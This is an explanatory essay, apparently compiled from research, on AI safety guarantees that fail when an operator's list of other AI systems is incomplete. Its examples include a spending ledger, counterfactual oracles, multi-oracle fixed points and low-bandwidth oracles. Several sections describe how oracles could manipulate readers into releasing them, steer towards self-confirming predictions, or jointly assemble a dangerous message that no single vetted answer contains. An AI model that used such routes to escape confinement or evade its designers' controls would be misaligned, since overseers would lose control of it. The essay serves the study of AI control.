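# AI safety designs that depend on listing every other AI system

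## How a safety guarantee comes to depend on a list of other AI systems

A safety argument for an AI system is meant to show that the system will not cause some specified harm. Such arguments range from informal essays to computer-checked proofs. Some of them hold only if the operator (the person or organisation that designs or runs the system and relies on the argument) has correctly identified every other AI system that can affect it. An unlisted agent is an AI system that can affect the protected system or its results but that the operator missed, so the argument does not cover it.

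AI agents have made this a practical problem. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by using tools to do things like send messages, edit files or place orders. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes agents that increasingly buy services, exchange information and delegate work on behalf of people or other agents. Any of these agents may encounter others that its operator has never heard of.

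Suppose a company gives one purchasing agent a budget of 2,000 euros and uses software to keep a ledger. Before each purchase, the software records the most the purchase can cost, including fees, and only then asks the payment provider for a single-use card with that limit. It refuses any purchase that would push the ledger's total above 2,000 euros. For payment j, let a<sub>j</sub> be the amount charged, u<sub>j</sub> the card's limit and r<sub>j</sub> the ledger entry. The provider never charges more than the limit, and the limit never exceeds the entry, so a<sub>j</sub> ≤ u<sub>j</sub> ≤ r<sub>j</sub>. Total charges therefore cannot exceed the ledger's total, which cannot exceed 2,000 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues prove a result of this form for one paying agent, however hostile, as part of a scheme in which an agent must supply a proof before each action runs.

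Now suppose the accounts department runs a second agent, which renews software subscriptions and has the account's password. This agent pays 300 euros directly from the account. The ledger shows 1,900 euros spent, but the account is down 2,200, even though the purchasing agent has followed every rule.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that only the ledger software sends payment requests to the provider, and the subscription agent made that assumption false. Ciliberto and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and show how the guarantee fails if the purchasing agent itself can bypass the ledger to make payments. The guarantee fails in the same way if a different agent has the password.

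### What a proof covers

A guarantee of this kind rests on a proof that the harm does not happen if the world matches the model. The proof cannot establish that the world matches the model.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, illustrated the point with an American early-warning system that in 1960 mistook radar echoes from the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. Proving that the software met its specification would not have helped, because the designers had not thought of the moon and the specification left it out too. Smith concluded that people could not sleep more easily even if every automatic launch system were proved correct. Ladkin, in a commentary on the essay, calls that conclusion drastic, and one need not agree with Smith entirely. The ledger proof is useful because anyone who tried to write it out would find, for example, that a ledger that recorded spending only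 when receipts arrived would leave cards already issued uncovered for a while. But reasoning about the ledger cannot establish how many agents have the password.

### The closed-world assumption

The operator often gets the premise that nobody else pays from a record in which nobody else appears. This step relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is not on record as false or absent. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defined it for systems that answer questions by logical deduction. In the paper's example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not go there. Formally, for every property P and every named individual c, if the database does not prove P(c), one adds "not P(c)" to it, and then reasons from the enlarged database as usual.

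Treating anything unlisted as false is practical because negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones. Nobody could write down every flight that does not exist, or every agent that lacks a password. Reiter acknowledged that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain", but he thought most applications could meet that requirement. An airline can, since it writes its own timetable. An operator can't be sure its inventory of AI agents is complete, because other people start agents without asking.

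A second, stricter assumption is that the individuals named in the database are all the individuals that exist. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, called this domain closure. Suppose an inventory names agents A and B and records that A has the password. Applied to the named agents, the closed-world rule implies that B does not have the password, but it implies nothing about an agent C that is missing from the inventory. The ledger proof requires that no agent can make a payment that bypasses the ledger, so an operator who relies on an inventory must also assume that no unlisted agent exists. Reiter's third assumption is that different names always belong to different individuals. It fails when one party appears under several names, which matters wherever a safety argument counts participants.

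The closed-world rule can also produce contradictions when the operator has only partial knowledge. Suppose the operator knows that either A or B has the password but not which. The records do not prove that A has it, so the rule gives "not A". They do not prove that B has it either, so the rule gives "not B", which contradicts what the operator knows. Reiter's *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases* (1983) offers a way to record an individual that exists but whose identity is unknown. The individual gets a new name, say ω, with no assumption that ω differs from anyone already listed. In the paper's example, a database lists suppliers A and B, and a new record says that an unknown supplier ω provides part p3. It then no longer follows from the database that A does not supply p3, since A might be ω.

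Acknowledging a suspected agent as an unknown is the honest way to treat it, but each acknowledged unknown rules out negative conclusions such as "nobody else can do this", which a safety argument needs. This approach also helps only with agents that somebody already suspects.

(The phrase has a looser use in current writing on AI agents. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call a task open-world when the conditions for a valid action are still unsettled while the agent works, whether or not other agents are around.)

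### The qualification problem

The conditions missing from the ledger argument, such as that no second agent has the password and that nobody can edit the ledger, belong to a list with no natural end. McCarthy explained why in his 1980 essay *Circumscription*, using the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is too unwieldy to use, and "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements". The impossibility of listing every condition an action needs to succeed is called the qualification problem.

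McCarthy's illustration is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The standard solution takes eleven crossings. McCarthy imagines a listener who proposes walking to a bridge instead. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out either. When told there is no bridge, the listener suggests a helicopter, and when shown the standard solution, he objects that the boat may leak.

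In McCarthy's account, the solver conjectures that the things known to be relevant are the only relevant things. McCarthy turned this conjecture into a formal rule, circumscription, and Reiter thought it seemed to capture the closed-world assumption correctly. Under circumscription, unlike in ordinary logic, adding a premise can invalidate a conclusion that followed without it. For example, adding the sentence "there is a bridge a mile upstream" removes the conclusion that the boat is the only way across, although the new sentence contradicts nothing in the puzzle.

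The ledger argument contains both sorts of reasoning, which helps to explain why its flaw is hard to see. The operator first concludes that there is no other payer because the inventory shows none, and then deduces the spending limit by ordinary logic. News of the subscription agent overturns the first step but leaves the deduction valid, so a reviewer who checks only the deduction will find nothing wrong. McCarthy observed that in puzzles circumscription works as a rule of inference, "while in life it is a rule of conjecture". When a safety argument ends in a theorem, readers can easily mistake the conjecture in it for an inference.

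Assigning a small probability to an unlisted agent can help when the operator has at least imagined that the agent exists. McCarthy considered the same approach for bridges and was unpersuaded. People usually settle on the normal reading of a situation before unusual possibilities occur to them, so they never assign those possibilities a probability. Machine learning has a related difficulty with realizability, the assumption that the true state of affairs is in the learning system's set of hypotheses.

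### How other agents enter an argument

A safety argument can refer to other agents by name, by type, by how many there are, or by the channels they can use, so it doesn't always need a list of individual systems. The payment case has a version of each of these approaches.

| Other agents enter | Premise | An unlisted agent makes it false if |
|---|---|---|
| By name | Only agent A has the password | it has the password |
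| By type | Every agent with the password checks the ledger and enters its payment there | it has the password and ignores the ledger |
| By number | Only one agent uses the ledger at a time | it uses the ledger while another agent does |
| By channel | The provider accepts payments only from the ledger software | it finds a route that the operator left open |

A premise that names the agents is the most fragile, because any newcomer with the password makes it false, however well the newcomer behaves. A premise about the agents' types still holds if newcomers are of the right type, but it may be too weak to support the guarantee. Suppose the ledger stands at 1,500 euros and two agents of the approved type read it at the same moment. Each finds that a purchase of 400 would stay within the limit, so each records its payment and pays, and the total reaches 2,300, which is over the limit. The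 argument therefore also needed a premise about the number of agents.

Programmers faced this problem long before AI agents. *Three Early Formal Approaches*, a 2023 paper on proofs about programs that run at the same time, gives a simple example. If a program runs alone and stores 42 in a variable x, the next read of x is guaranteed to return 42. That guarantee no longer holds if a second program can write to x before the read.

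A premise about channels requires the operator to know every route to the payment provider, not every AI agent. The list of routes may also be incomplete, but the operator builds or rents many of these routes and can close them, whereas nobody has such control over the world's AI agents.

### Contact, shared surroundings and prediction

How an unlisted agent reaches the protected system matters as much as how it enters the safety argument. The simplest route is direct contact, in which agents exchange messages, goods or money. A counterparty is another party's agent that deals directly with the operator's agent. The operator has a fair chance of noticing counterparties because its own agent receives their messages.

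Agents can affect each other through a shared environment without communicating, as the purchasing agent and the subscription agent did by drawing on the same account. Even an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, can affect its environment, because people read its answers and act on them, and other AI systems may too. This influence becomes a safety problem when the oracle is trained with reward, a numerical score that designers give a system for its outputs or actions. Training adjusts the system towards whatever scored well, whether or not the designers foresaw it. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions could therefore score well by choosing predictions that come true because people believe them. One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, earns reward only on the rare occasions when its answer is hidden from everyone, including every other AI system.

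The least familiar way for one AI system to influence another is through prediction. A seller's agent might study the model behind a purchasing agent, work out that it accepts any price under its limit, and set its prices accordingly before the two interact. The protected system can also do the predicting, and change its own behaviour because of what it expects a distant agent to do.

Whether it should do so is a question for decision theory, the study of which choice is rational given an agent's beliefs and goals. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should weigh only what its act will cause. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. FDT agents might cooperate without communicating, each acting on its prediction of how the other reasons, which is called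 acausal trade. A firewall between two agents stops direct contact but not prediction, since an agent needs only some knowledge of how the other thinks to predict it. Limits on what the protected system can do still limit the consequences.

### Graceful degradation

Any of the arguments discussed so far could have a false premise, and the resulting harm varies widely. Let e measure how much influence the omitted agent has, and let L(e) be the largest loss this influence can add beyond what the argument allowed for. A guarantee shows graceful degradation if it weakens at most in proportion to the error in its assumptions, so that L(e) ≤ k·e for some known constant k and a small omission adds only a small loss.

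The spending limit degrades gracefully against the subscription agent. If that agent can spend at most e euros outside the ledger, total spending stays within 2,000 + e euros, so k is 1. Strictly speaking, the original guarantee is false as soon as e exceeds zero, but if e is 300, the company exceeds its limit by at most 300 euros.

A guarantee of secrecy, by contrast, fails completely as soon as the list omits one agent that matters. In the travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues use as their running example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's visa and may send a passport only to the designated consulate. If an unlisted agent has a copy of the passport and sends it to one wrong address, that message does nearly all the possible harm, and further messages add little.

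The measure of influence must also be chosen carefully. An agent that cannot make payments but can delete ledger entries has zero influence when influence is measured in euros spent. Yet if it deletes an entry for 1,900 euros, the purchasing agent will in good faith spend that money again. If influence is measured in deletions, the loss is at most 2,000 euros per deletion. That is proportional in the technical sense, but it gives no protection if the agent can delete entries without limit.

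To use a bound of this kind, the operator needs an upper limit on e that holds even for agents nobody has identified. An inventory of agents can't provide that limit, but a bank's cap on spending from the whole account can. If the bank caps spending at 2,500 euros, the company can exceed its 2,000-euro budget by at most 500 euros, however many unlisted agents have the password.

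## Prediction systems rewarded only when nobody reads their answer

The influence of an oracle, or question-answering system, can't be capped at a single point the way a bank caps spending from an account, because anyone who reads an answer can act on it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt et al., 2019) gives the example of a respected oracle that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, which causes the bankruptcy.

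A self-confirming prediction, or fixed point, is an answer that is still correct after people have reacted to it. A question can have several such answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle answers 0.1, people put in little effort and money, and 0.1 turns out to be right. If it answers 0.9, they put in a lot, and 0.9 turns out to be right. Nothing in the question favours either number, so an oracle that picks one is also choosing how likely her company is to succeed.

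Other questions have no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A prediction above 70% triggers the care and turns out far too high, while a prediction of 70% or below leaves the patient without it and turns out too low. The most accurate prediction is exactly 70%, which misses by 20 points and leaves the risk at 90%. An oracle that maximised its accuracy score would therefore predict 70%, and more patients would die than if it had predicted a higher risk.

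Machine learning researchers call these effects performative prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that under reasonable assumptions about how the world responds, the answer with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. An oracle that maximizes its expected score therefore tends to report something it does not believe. More worryingly, it also gains from making the world easier to predict. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones, since living humans are harder to predict than dead ones.

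### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed removing the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers by rewarding it only when its answer cannot influence anyone. They deliberately made the pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle from confinement, and that release would bring it the maximum reward.

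What happens after the oracle answers a question depends on a random draw. Usually the software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. With some small probability, an erasure event occurs instead. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true outcome and sets the reward by comparing the answer with it.

Let F be the quantity in question, say a company's profit, and let o be the oracle's answer. Let E be the erasure event, and let I<sub>E</sub> equal 1 if it occurs and 0 otherwise. The reward is

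R = I<sub>E</sub> · S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is S = −(F − o)². Writing 𝔼 for expected value, the expected score is then −Var(F) − (𝔼(F) − o)². If o has no effect on F, the oracle cannot change the first term, and the second is highest, at zero, when o = 𝔼(F).

The condition "if o has no effect on F" is what fails for ordinary oracles, and the factor I<sub>E</sub> restores it. The oracle's expected reward is P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E]. The random draw fixes P(E), so the oracle can only work on the second factor, which concerns cases where nobody reads o. In those cases F cannot depend on o, so 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o. The best answer is therefore

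o = 𝔼(F | E),

the expected outcome if nobody reads the answer. The right-hand side doesn't contain o, so there is no loop to solve and no choice between fixed points. An answer designed to bring about the oracle's release earns nothing either, because it works only on people who read it, and by then the episode has ended with zero reward.

The derivation needs a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate and an oracle that cares only about its reward for the current question. It also needs questions that resolve whether or not anyone sees the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment will work: the oracle has a reason to answer well only if doctors actually test the treatment when an erasure occurs. (Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, gives up this protection, since people always read its answers, and relies on a short list of safe ones.)

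According to Hubinger and colleagues, training the oracle without erasures on historical data, which its predictions cannot have affected, doesn't settle whether it will take its own influence into account once people start reading its predictions. Such data contain no case where the oracle's prediction influenced the outcome, but also no case where it should have influenced the outcome and didn't. Erasures do settle this, but Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in an essay on the ways an oracle's training can generalise, note that the system then learns only from the small share of questions with hidden answers, which makes training slow and expensive.

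### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company i earns 26 − i, so the first company earns 25 and the last earns nothing. If people read it, investors and consumers react, and the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of its predicted profit.

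The network learned only from erasures, and its error went to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For a company with a baseline of 6, the network learns to answer 6, and once people read that answer, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-confirming answer would have been 10.5.

The counterfactual oracle correctly answers a question that its readers may not have asked. Heitzig objects that anyone who asks and then reads the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. How much this matters depends on what the answer is for. In the intensive care example, a counterfactual oracle would answer 90%, the doctors would step in, and most of the patients would live. More generally, Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want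 predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. But someone deciding how much to pay for the company's shares would rather hear 7.8.

### A second oracle

The derivation shows only that this oracle's answer has no effect on F when E occurs. Other oracles' answers may still affect F. An operator who reads 𝔼(F | E) as "what would happen without oracles" is making the closed-world assumption that, because no other oracle is on record, none exists.

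Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a version of this problem. They warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because doing so risks "nullifying the careful construction of the counterfactual design". Let E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> be the two oracles' erasure events. The operator wants 𝔼(F | E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>), the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle's reward depends only on E<sub>1</sub>, so it reports 𝔼(F | E<sub>1</sub>), and in most cases where E<sub>1</sub> occurs, people read the second oracle's answer.

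The rule against repeating a question whose answer was erased applies to the operator's own staff, and even they might not follow it. Hudson and Treutlein expect people to want answers to all their questions, and so to reword an erased question or split it into smaller ones. The rule can't stop another company from asking the same question, because that company has its own oracle and doesn't know that an answer was erased.

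Hudson and Treutlein develop that case. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle, and each asks it about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own answer, but it takes into account that people will see DeepMind's. DeepMind's oracle does the same with the roles swapped. If one oracle's answer weren't a fixed point (a self-confirming prediction), the other would predict the world's reaction to that answer, the first would then have to predict the reaction to the new answer, and so on. The process stops only at a fixed point or when the oracles run out of computing power, so together they search for the kind of prediction each was built to avoid.

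Having each oracle predict a world where it doesn't exist, instead of one where nobody reads its answer, doesn't help. With n such oracles, each predicts a world that contains the other n − 1, which results in n rounds of the same iteration.

A single oracle can run into the problem too. Suppose it assumes that it doesn't exist, and someone asks it an important question. The question is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer, so the oracle predicts that they will build another one and ask that. The successor would reason the same way about its own successor, and the answer passes back down the chain until it settles at a fixed point. The operator's list is missing a system that nobody has built yet. This case seems to matter mostly for questions about the distant future. If a question resolves within a week, people don't have time to build a successor, but they can still ask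 a rival oracle that already exists.

Hudson and Treutlein argue this in words, without an experiment. Part of the original guarantee survives, because neither oracle's answer has any effect in the cases where it is rewarded, so neither can raise its own reward by manipulating readers. But the claim about what the answer means fails. It is much less clear whether a fixed point that two oracles reach by accident is as dangerous as one that a single oracle selects. No one is choosing it for its predictability, and the process looks more like a bank run than a deliberate plan. Still, the operator adopted the design to avoid self-confirming predictions and now gets them without any sign that something has gone wrong.

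### What the toy rule gives for two oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran their experiment with only one oracle. The figures from here on come from a new calculation that applies their profit rule to cases they did not try.

For example, a company might have a baseline profit of b = 10. If people read an answer o, the profit is 0.7 × 10 + 0.6o = 7 + 0.6o. A single counterfactual oracle answers 10, the baseline profit. The self-confirming answer is 17.5, the solution to o = 7 + 0.6o.

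Now let two identical oracles answer the question, and let q be the probability that the second oracle's answer is hidden too, given that the first one's is. Suppose readers give full weight to whichever answer they can see. In the cases that determine its reward, each oracle faces a profit of 10 with probability q and a profit of 7 + 0.6o with probability 1 − q, where o is the other oracle's answer. Since the two are identical, their answers agree:

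o = 10q + (1 − q)(7 + 0.6o), so o = 10(0.7 + 0.3q) / (0.4 + 0.6q).

If the erasures always coincide, q is 1 and both oracles answer 10, as the operator wants. If each oracle draws independently and hides 1% of its answers, q is 0.01 and both answer about 17.3. If the erasures never coincide, they answer 17.5. Independent draws at any realistic rate therefore remove nearly all of the protection. More frequent erasures help only slowly, and the oracles still answer about 12.1 when each hides half of its answers.

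This can happen even if neither oracle has information about the other. If a network like the one in the experiment were trained on cases where its own prediction was hidden, the profits in its training data would already include the reaction to the other oracle's answer. Its answer would start near 13 if the other oracle was answering 10. The other oracle would then be trained on profits near 14.8, and retraining would move both answers towards 17.5. Neither operator would see an anomaly, because each network's error on its own hidden predictions would go to zero, as it did in the original experiment.

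### An omitted oracle with a tenth of the influence

Suppose the operator finds all the major oracles and persuades their owners to share one erasure event, but misses a smaller one. Let the listed oracles together hold nine tenths of the influence on readers and the unlisted oracle one tenth. Under the profit rule, an answer o with full influence moves the profit by 0.6o − 3 from its baseline of 10. Assume that each group moves it in proportion to its share, and that erasures in the two groups practically never coincide. With o for the listed oracles' answer and u for the unlisted one's,

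o = 10 + 0.1(0.6u − 3) and u = 10 + 0.9(0.6o − 3).

The solution is o ≈ 10.5 and u ≈ 13.0. Omitting one system shifts the listed answer by about 5%, leaving it far below 17.5. The listed answer is also about 10.5 if the unlisted system is an ordinary forecaster with no erasures.

In this model, the error is at most 4.8 times the omitted share of influence. An unlisted oracle with 1% of the influence shifts the answer by about 0.05, and one with half the influence shifts it by about 2.1. Because the error grows gradually with the omitted share, a shared erasure event is worth having even when the list is incomplete.

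The factor of 4.8 assumes that the unlisted system is trying to predict the profit. If it announces 100 instead, its tenth of the influence raises the listed answer to 15.7. The operator therefore needs a limit on both how extreme the unlisted answer can be and how many people follow it.

The other problem is that people who have come to rely on forecasts might well turn to the unlisted oracle when the listed answers are erased. The calculation assumed they would still give it its usual tenth of their attention. If they instead give it full weight during an erasure, the two equations become o = 7 + 0.6u and u = 7 + 0.6o, and every oracle is back at 17.5. The result therefore depends on the unlisted oracle's share of attention during an erasure, and its ordinary market share may be a poor guide to that.

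### Many predictors of one outcome

Researchers outside AI safety have studied cases where several predictors affect the same outcome, which they call multiplayer performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the example of banks that predict which customers will repay a loan. The banks may compete for the same customers, have separate customers who also watch what the other banks do, or have customers who are entirely isolated from the other banks. Omitting a predictor is harmless only in the last case, and forecasts of prices or profits rarely fit it.

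The field's central concept is performative stability. A set of models is stable if no player could do better by switching its own model, given the data that all the deployed models produce. A stable set is the counterpart of a fixed point, and 17.5 is the stable answer in the profit example. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, prove that under mild assumptions players reach a stable outcome by repeatedly retraining on the latest data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any players that use no-regret algorithms, which over time do nearly as well as the best single model would have done in hindsight. Its example is a group of navigation apps whose routing advice together affects commute times. The proof considers each player separately and uses only that player's no-regret guarantee.

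These theorems support the step in Hudson and Treutlein's argument that looks most speculative, that separate predictors will find a fixed point together without trying to, but they also limit it. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove that when several decision makers predict the same outcome, the process can also become unstable, and eventually chaotic in the formal sense, if they update too aggressively. The listed oracle's answer would then not settle on any value.

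*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives a reason to include small predictors on the list, even though each has little influence. The paper measures how far a firm can shift the population through its choice of predictor, and analyses an economy in which each participant picks one of several firms at random. As the number of firms grows, each one's power shrinks towards zero and its best strategy becomes that of a forecaster with no influence. Yet the symmetric equilibrium approaches the performatively stable point of an economy with a single firm. The population still responds to the firms' combined predictions, but no firm has a reason to take that response into account.

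The profit rule shows the same pattern. Let n equal oracles have erasures that never coincide.

| Number of oracles | Answer if readers turn to the answers still visible | Answer if each oracle keeps its 1/n share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 17.5 | 17.3 |

With a hundred oracles, hiding one answer changes almost nothing, so each oracle predicts roughly what will happen in a world with many oracles. The error bound in the previous example therefore depends on the combined influence of all unlisted oracles, including those too small for anyone to have looked for.

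### Sharing one erasure event

The obvious fix is for all oracle owners to take their random draws from one public source and erase their answers to a given question at the same time. Then q = 1 in the formula, and the answer returns to 10.

This remedy requires a complete list of the oracles that can influence the outcome, because every one of them has to join. The owners also have to agree on what counts as the same question, since a forecast of chip prices affects forecasts of computer prices. And each owner has a motive to cheat, because anyone who quietly publishes a forecast during a shared erasure has no competitors. Forecasts from outside the scheme therefore have the most influence during erasures, when the scheme needs the outcome to be unaffected by any forecast.

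Holtman offers a variant in which the erasures happen only in the planning world, a model inside the system that it uses to work out its answer. Real people always see the answer, but the system computes it as if they didn't. An operator could in principle also erase answers from other companies' oracles in the planning world without their consent. This would remove the need for cooperation, but the operator would still need to know about the other oracles, because it can erase answers only from those that the model represents as oracles.

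### Assuming a world without oracles

Hudson and Treutlein conclude that fixed points from interacting oracles go away only if each oracle predicts a world where oracles do not and cannot exist. Oracles must be impossible in that world because people who merely lacked them would start building a successor.

Nobody knows how to train such a system. Ordinary erasures work because the operator can hide an answer at random and see what happens, but no random draw can produce an outcome from a world where oracles are impossible. The answers would also be less useful the more that world differs from ours. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that such a system might still produce good research on AI alignment, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

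This approach replaces the list of names with a definition, so an unknown oracle no longer matters as long as it falls under the general term "oracle". But someone has to define the term, and Hudson and Treutlein doubt that this can be done cleanly. Trading programs have produced self-fulfilling crashes, and people produce asset bubbles even without such programs, so a definition wide enough to cover every influential predictor would include much of the economy.

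Hubinger and colleagues consider a milder version in which predictors exist but people ignore them. They worry that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor. A model told to assume that people ignore one may infer that something strange is happening in the world it is predicting, such as the presence of a deceptive AI, and its predictions would then reflect that.

Hudson and Treutlein also suggest replacing the oracle, in the imagined world, with a much simpler one that gives fixed probabilities. Under the profit rule, if this stand-in always answered 10, the real oracle would answer 13. Using a stand-in prevents a search for fixed points when there is only one oracle, and it gives people in the imagined world less reason to look for a substitute. Other companies' oracles would each need a stand-in too, so the design would again depend on listing them.

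### Scoring oracles against each other

Hudson's 2025 paper treats having several predictors as an advantage. A decision maker asks at least two of them what would happen under each available action, then chooses an action. Since predictions affect the outcome through that choice, a predictor cannot use its prediction for a given action to influence the outcome further.

The method fails with a single predictor, because the predictor can distort the decision maker's choice. In an example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, the decision maker wants outcome A. Action 1 leads to A with probability 0.5, and action 2 with probability 0.25. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes action 1, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If the predictor instead claims that action 1 gives only a 0.2 chance of A, the decision maker takes action 2, where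 the outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to about −0.56.

Hudson proposes rewarding each predictor with its own score minus the average score of the others. If an action that is easier to predict raises everyone's score equally, the differences stay the same, so no predictor gains by steering the choice. Hudson proves that with two or more predictors and a suitable rule for combining their reports, the decision maker takes the action it truly prefers in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scores of this kind achieve this, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

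Experiments in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes agree with the theory. Models trained without the zero-sum objective became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then became much worse. The decision maker's results stopped improving early with these models but kept improving with models trained on the zero-sum objective. Training with that objective also removed manipulation from models that had already learned it. The theorems assume that all predictors know the true probabilities, and Hudson lists loosening this assumption as future work.

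To run this contest, the operator needs only two or more predictors of its own, not a list of the world's oracles. But the design does make an assumption about outsiders, because it requires that predictions affect the outcome only through the decision maker's choice. If other companies' AI systems read the predictions and react to them, the predictions can again influence the outcome. Suppose, under the profit rule, that two competing oracles publish forecasts, outside investors follow the average of the two, and a zero-sum rule scores each oracle by its squared error relative to the other's. The only equilibrium is for both to answer 17.5. Keeping the predictions confidential would prevent outsiders from reacting to them, and an operator can at least attempt this without knowing who might be reading.

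### Publishing a set of answers

The newest proposals assume that people will react to an answer, and they try to prevent the oracle from choosing between fixed points. They grew out of Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a system that estimates probabilities from a learned model of the world and has no goals of its own.

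*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the training process never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor learns to treat a published answer as an intervention in the world and to forecast what would follow from it. Separate, auditable code then looks for an answer q that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing q. If there are several such answers, the code chooses among them by explicit criteria. For the example company, this procedure would openly publish 17.5.

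In this design, the predictor has to model other oracles as part of the world, so the operator does not need to name them. However, Bengio and colleagues state the safety theorem for a single predictor and leave open whether it still holds when several interact.

Heitzig wants to remove even the choice that remains in the auditable code. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, which a fixed mathematical rule determines. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle announced the set C. Readers may narrow C down to a smaller set C′ and act on that, so Heitzig requires C to contain exactly the values f(C′) for every subset C′ of C, including the empty set, which stands for no answer. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which always exists. If people's reactions don't affect the event, the set contains a single number.

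Under some conditions, if the oracle may report only intervals, the result runs from the outcome with no answer to the fixed point that people would reach by starting there and asking repeatedly. For the example company, the interval is 10 to 17.5. Reporting it is honest, because it contains both the counterfactual answer and the self-confirming one, but it may be too wide to act on. The smallest set can also leave out fixed points. In one version of the startup example, where the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, the set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. A variant that treats all fixed points alike gives everything from 0.1 to 0.9.

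Heitzig's rule contains no list of oracles, but it takes the reaction function f as given. This function includes any other oracle that responds to the announcement and any that people would consult if this one gave no answer. An unlisted oracle does no harm if it always reacts as the model assumes. If it doesn't, f is wrong, and the rule computes the correct set for the wrong function. The operator could look for such errors by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but only for announcements already made. The operator can never observe how the world would have reacted to an answer the oracle did not give, which Heitzig names as an open problem.

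## Systems that are harmless alone and harmful together

A low-bandwidth oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed alongside the counterfactual oracle, can answer only from a short list, L, that its operator has vetted beforehand. In the extreme case, L contains only "yes" and "no". To allow longer answers, the operator estimates the length of the shortest message that could persuade someone to release the oracle, and permits only answers shorter than that.

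This oracle can still make self-confirming predictions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking it questions whose best answer is the same whether or not it replies. But if L was vetted correctly, no single entry in it can get the oracle released.

### Two halves of a message

The operator vets only one answer at a time. Suppose the operator is confident that each of the 32 possible 5-bit messages is safe. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, so the operator asks one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. The reader now sees one of 1,024 possible pairs of messages. The operator hasn't vetted these pairs, and one of them may get both oracles released.

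Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to remove the oracles' reason to choose that pair. The operator runs the first oracle, checks whether its five bits are correct, gives it its reward and shuts it down, and only then starts the second. By the time anyone can read the whole message, the first oracle has nothing left to gain from it. This works only if the operator can check the first half on its own. If the check has to wait for the second half, both rewards are still open when people read the full message, and each oracle can gain by supplying its part of the dangerous one. (Even oracles that run in sequence might reach a deal by predicting each other.)

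An operator can schedule its own oracles but not a rival's. If the first answer takes a week to check, its readers may consult another company's oracle during that week. Whether this matters depends on how likely the outside oracle is to complete the dangerous message. Let an honest answer earn r on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the dangerous half earn s if nothing comes of it, and let release earn 1. If p is the chance that another system supplies the missing half, the oracle does better with the dangerous half when

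p + (1 − p)s > r, or p > (r − s)/(1 − s).

If honesty earns r = 0.9 and s = 0.5, p must exceed 0.8. On a hard question where honesty earns only 0.55, with s unchanged, p must exceed only 0.1. An unlisted oracle therefore matters most for hard questions, which are presumably the ones people most want to ask.

Vetting every combination instead would mean checking more than a million for just four such oracles, and the operator would need to know that there are four.

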